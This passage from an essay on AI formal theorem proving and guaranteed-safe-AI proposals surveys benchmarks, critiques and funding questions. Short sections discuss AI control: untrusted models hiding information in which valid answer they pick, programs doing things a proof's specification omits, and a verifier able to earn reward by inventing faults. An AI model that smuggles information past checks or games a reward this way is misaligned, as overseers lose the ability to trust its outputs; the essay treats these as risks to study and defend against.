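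Calculus causes similar trouble at a lower level. With 32 attempts per problem, the first Goedel-Prover solved 50% of FormalMATH's undergraduate algebra problems, 2% of those on differentiation and none on integration. Yu and colleagues blame its training data, which consisted mostly of algebra and applied mathematics. That can't be the whole explanation, because the prover solved 34% of the precalculus problems even though precalculus was also rare in the data. In the later test on 21 problems, none of the three general-purpose models proved any of the integral or series problems, with or without an informal proof. For one integral, all three found the correct argument, Laplace's method, but each Lean file contained a `sorry`. *MathCoPilot* attributes such failures partly to missing libraries.

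Mathlib can also have the definitions a field needs but lack the theorems its proofs rely on. Number theory is the largest subject in Live Lean Triathlon because Mathlib makes its theorems easy to state. Yet the team had complete formal proofs for only 7 of the 37 number theory theorems and 4 of the 15 in combinatorics. An informal proof may cite, in half a line, a classical result that nobody has formalized.

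These measurements are evidence against a simple version of the dependence claim. In 2025, R1 was the best of the four graded models at informal algebra but the worst at proving the same theorems in Lean, so mathematical ability alone was not enough to produce formal proofs. Models also needed to know Lean and Mathlib. Specialised training gave them only part of that knowledge, but general-purpose models have since acquired much of it, along with tools to correct their mistakes. As models get better at Lean, more of their failures come from informal reasoning, starting with problems like those in FATE-X, where even the best model's informal reasoning was usually wrong.

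## What dependence on general models means for formal proving as safety work

Some researchers want better provers to prove facts about AI systems and the software around them, as well as about mathematics. If provers do depend on general models, such proofs will probably keep getting easier to produce. But general-purpose models will be writing them, and some safety plans relied on a narrow tool with little knowledge outside mathematics.

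### The case for machine-checked safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes safeguards with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

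Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs mainly because testing can find failures but can't rule them out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

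Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Improvised testing is at level 1. Level 9 requires a sound limit on the probability of failure, which can be a formal proof that failure is impossible. Level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof themselves. The researchers consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, and people need to understand only that code.

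Such proofs take too much work for most projects today. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took more than 20 person-years, according to Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*. They argue that neural provers could reduce the work enough to make verification practical for ordinary software. Language models increase the need for verification because the code they write often has bugs and security flaws.

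Dalrymple and colleagues also outline how to train the prover. Language models would translate statements from the mathematics and computer science literature into a formal language, and the prover would try to prove them, possibly using informal proof sketches. Successful proofs would train the prover, and statements that were both provable and useful would train the translator. They consider this fairly safe because the prover would learn little about the world beyond these subjects and could act only by adding facts to a library.

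A later defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, drops chatbots from its goals, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation, and concentrates on areas such as power grids, supply chains and critical software. Its most convincing argument is that verified software leaves attackers fewer bugs to find, whereas AI tools that find bugs are as useful to attackers as to defenders.

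### What a proof leaves out

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people should be "extremely skeptical" of claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. One of his examples is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that it would land safely or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. He also asks how anyone could confirm that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

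Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that proving a system safe relative to a world model only moves the problem, because the developer still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people studied the threats directly.

The defenders reply that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as it errs on the side of caution. If a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it is right whether the temperature is 20 or 40. Operators can also monitor the system and switch to a simpler backup when observations don't match the model's predictions.

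One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful guarantees of this kind are feasible, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The point about monitoring is too strong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can detect when it isn't. Feasibility is a more serious concern, because a model cautious enough to be safe may rule out too much. The defenders, for example, would test whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell, and they accept that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

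These criticisms are strongest for physical systems and vague goals such as avoiding harm, and weaker when the specification is itself software. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C into Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. The main requirement is that both programs behave the same, so the original program supplies much of the specification.

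### Should safety funders pay for better provers?

If provers improve whenever general-purpose models do, AI companies will pay for most of the progress anyway. Money from safety funders would then achieve more if spent on specifications, faithful formal statements, libraries and checkers. Dickson's criticism supports this, since he accepts that AI is likely to help with proving but sees modelling and specification as harder. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of provable safety replies that AI systems will become much better at mathematics. They have become much better, but this mostly helps with proving, which Dickson already considered easier.

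Results from 2026 support part of the funding argument, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, solved all of PutnamBench inside HOA without a specialised prover. But a funder can't assume every improvement in general models will carry over to formal proving. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, warns that gains on informal benchmarks don't by themselves show that a model can write formal proofs. Formal training can also greatly reduce the compute needed for proofs. It helped ByteDance's agentic prover beat the earlier Seed-Prover with about a forty-fifth of the compute, and savings on that scale would matter to anyone trying to verify millions of lines of software.

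There is also direct evidence that faithful translation needs work. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) tests how well a model writes Lean inside existing research projects, where definitions and hypotheses often differ from those in the original papers. Training on 3,431 tasks from such projects raised the share of complete proofs from 11% to 20% on tasks from other projects. The share of statements that agreed with the project's own version rose from 30% to 39%. Specialised data therefore produced an improvement that the model's general training had not, though most of its statements still didn't match the project's version.

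General-purpose models may also get better at writing specifications. The defenders of guaranteed safe AI expect assistants to draft specifications and look for counterexamples, so a funder could argue that this work needs no extra money either. But a specification, like any formal statement, can be wrong in ways Lean can't detect. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and Lean would accept the proof. Someone has to notice that the output should also contain the original items.

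The case for moving money away from provers is therefore strongest when the money would go to work that people must do or supervise themselves, such as reviewing specifications. The case for cutting funding for open tools and efficient provers is weaker, because AI companies may have little reason to build them for safety researchers. None of these experiments measures how much progress an extra dollar would buy in either area.

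### Checked proofs from untrusted models

Because Lean's check doesn't depend on who wrote a proof, safety researchers could use general-purpose models for most of the work instead of training a prover, and verification would become cheaper as those models improve. Goedel-Architect's cost of $0.44 per PutnamBench problem suggests how cheap proofs could become, though verifying large software projects is a very different task.

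However, dependence on general models removes one of the safeguards in the 2024 plan. A general-purpose model that writes proofs knows a great deal about the world, and in an agentic prover it can also run code. If it writes a program with a proof, Lean can confirm that the program meets its specification, but the program may also do things the specification doesn't mention. The checks also have to be strict, as DeepSeek's trouble with the `apply?` fault showed.

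To limit what a model could hide in its answers, the defenders propose requiring a second proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The model could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Most programming tasks have many correct answers, though. If 1,024 programs would meet the specification, the choice among them could carry ten bits. When a unique answer is impractical, the defenders suggest limiting how many bits the choice can carry.

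The proof checker's guarantee still holds when a prover depends on a general model, but it covers only the theorem that people asked for. Anyone relying on it still has to contain the model and examine the specification, so making proofs easier to produce reduces only part of the safety work.

### Proofs about programs

*On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether informal planning helps prove theorems from real projects in the proof assistant Rocq. The benchmark, CoqStoq, includes proofs about a compiler as well as formalized mathematics. The system, ReCent-Prover, first tries CoqHammer, an automation tool similar to Isabelle's Sledgehammer. If that fails, a general-purpose model writes a plan in English, and the system uses the plan to find lemmas and similar proofs in the library.

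One theorem from the mathematical part depends on the fact that

2ˢ · (m / 2ˢ) = m.

A search for lemmas that look like this formula mostly finds facts about exponents. The useful lemma is x · (y · z) = y · (x · z), which lets the prover move m to the front and cancel the powers of 2. It contains no exponents, but its English description matches the step in the plan for rearranging the multiplication.

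ReCent-Prover also has the model review risky steps that Rocq has accepted. One theorem about the compiler says that when two lists of data are joined, the result is correctly aligned in memory exactly when both parts are. The model began an induction on the first list after fixing its starting position. If the list starts at position 0 and its first item takes up 8 bytes, the remaining items start at position 8, but the induction hypothesis covers only position 0. Rocq reported no error because the step was valid, but it was useless for the proof. The review caught the problem, and the next attempt succeeded.

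Sun and colleagues tested each addition on 200 theorems, using OpenAI's o4-mini. CoqHammer alone proved 55.

| Search for lemmas and proofs | Review of steps | Theorems proved | Average tokens per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| By similar text | No | 118 | 30,000 |
| By English plan | No | 128 | 58,500 |
| By similar text | Yes | 130 | 45,500 |
| By English plan | Yes | 138 | 66,700 |

The plan adds ten theorems (5 percentage points) without the review and eight (4 points) with it. These gains are a little larger than the 2.5 points that a separate draft added to DSP+ on competition problems, but far smaller than what Numina-Lean-Agent gained from its informal prover. The plan also nearly doubles token use without the review. The review adds slightly more theorems than the plan and increases token use less.

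Informal reasoning therefore seems to help with these proofs too, but more by guiding the prover through a large library than by supplying an argument to translate. The alignment theorem needs only the right set-up for a routine induction. This may be common in software verification, but the scores combine software and mathematics, so they don't show how much the plans helped with programs alone.

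### Does training on Lean improve other reasoning?

If Lean's feedback improves general reasoning, funding formal provers could also speed up the development of the AI systems that safety funders are worried about.

The FATE results suggest little transfer, since Lean training had not made DeepSeek-Prover-V2 noticeably better at informal algebra.

Two newer results are more positive. *VeriLogic* (2026) describes training models on logic problems with feedback from Lean and reports better accuracy for three models on six logical reasoning benchmarks. But the method also uses Lean to repair failed proofs, so the improvement may not come from the training alone.

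Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more directly in *LeanPRM*. They asked a Claude model to write proofs in which every English step had a matching step in Lean. Lean found the first step that failed, and a second call to a language model judged whether the mistake was in the mathematics or only in the Lean code. The researchers kept the proofs that Lean accepted and those with mathematical mistakes. They then trained a small model to check informal proofs, giving it only the English steps, labelled as correct or incorrect, and no Lean code.

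They compared this checker with the same 4-billion-parameter model after other kinds of training. The table shows accuracy in per cent, which each benchmark measures in its own way.

| Further training | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Solving problems, with rewards for correct answers | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
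| Checking steps labelled by people | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Checking steps labelled with Lean's help | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |

The Lean-based labels worked best on four of the five benchmarks, including three made by other groups. Practice at solving problems didn't help, so the gain came from learning to check proofs. It is less clear how much of the gain came from Lean, because the human labels were for different problems and a language model had filtered the Lean results. The table also doesn't include a checker trained on the same proofs with labels from a language model alone.

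The labels were noisy as well. Another model audited 30 steps that the method had marked as unjustified assumptions and found 13 of them sound. The experiment measures how well a model checks proofs, so it doesn't show that Lean makes a model better at finding them.

A better checker could still lead to a better prover. DeepSeek showed this for proofs written in prose, without using Lean in the training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade informal proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (seriously flawed). Starting from a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, they trained a verifier to predict these grades, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its grade and the expert's.

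The verifier could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade, even if the faults it reported were made up. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades remained as accurate as before.

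The verifier then provided the reward for training a model to write proofs and grade its own work:

R = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × quality of self-assessment.

The quality of the self-assessment depends on whether the model's grade matches the verifier's and whether the faults it reports are real. A model gets 0 for a worthless proof that it claims is perfect, 0.24 for a worthless proof whose faults it explains accurately, and 1 for a correct proof with an accurate assessment. The model therefore has an incentive to look for its own mistakes and fix them before it answers.

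As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier on each new proof many times, then used the meta-verifier to check any faults the verifier reported. They trained the verifier on the results, and in the last two rounds of training this process replaced human graders entirely.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the criticisms from those checks, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians who graded the results judged that it solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. On 91 easier problems, it did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded those proofs, which may have favoured the model trained to score well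 on it.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues called it an open question whether anyone could check proofs rigorously without formal methods. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that an informal checker can be good enough to train a very strong prover, though passing 64 checks by a language model is weaker evidence of correctness than acceptance by Lean. Shao and colleagues expect better informal proving to benefit formal proving significantly, which fits the claim that formal proving depends on general models.

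For safety funders, the risk that work on formal proving speeds up general AI looks modest, because at least one company reached this level of informal proving without rewards from Lean. LeanPRM used Lean to train a better checker of informal proofs, and DeepSeek used a checker to train a better writer of them. The risk could grow if developers combine the two methods, though neither experiment tested the whole chain from Lean's feedback to better informal proofs. Combining them would also help safety work, because people need reliable checkers for the many AI-written arguments that nobody can express in Lean.
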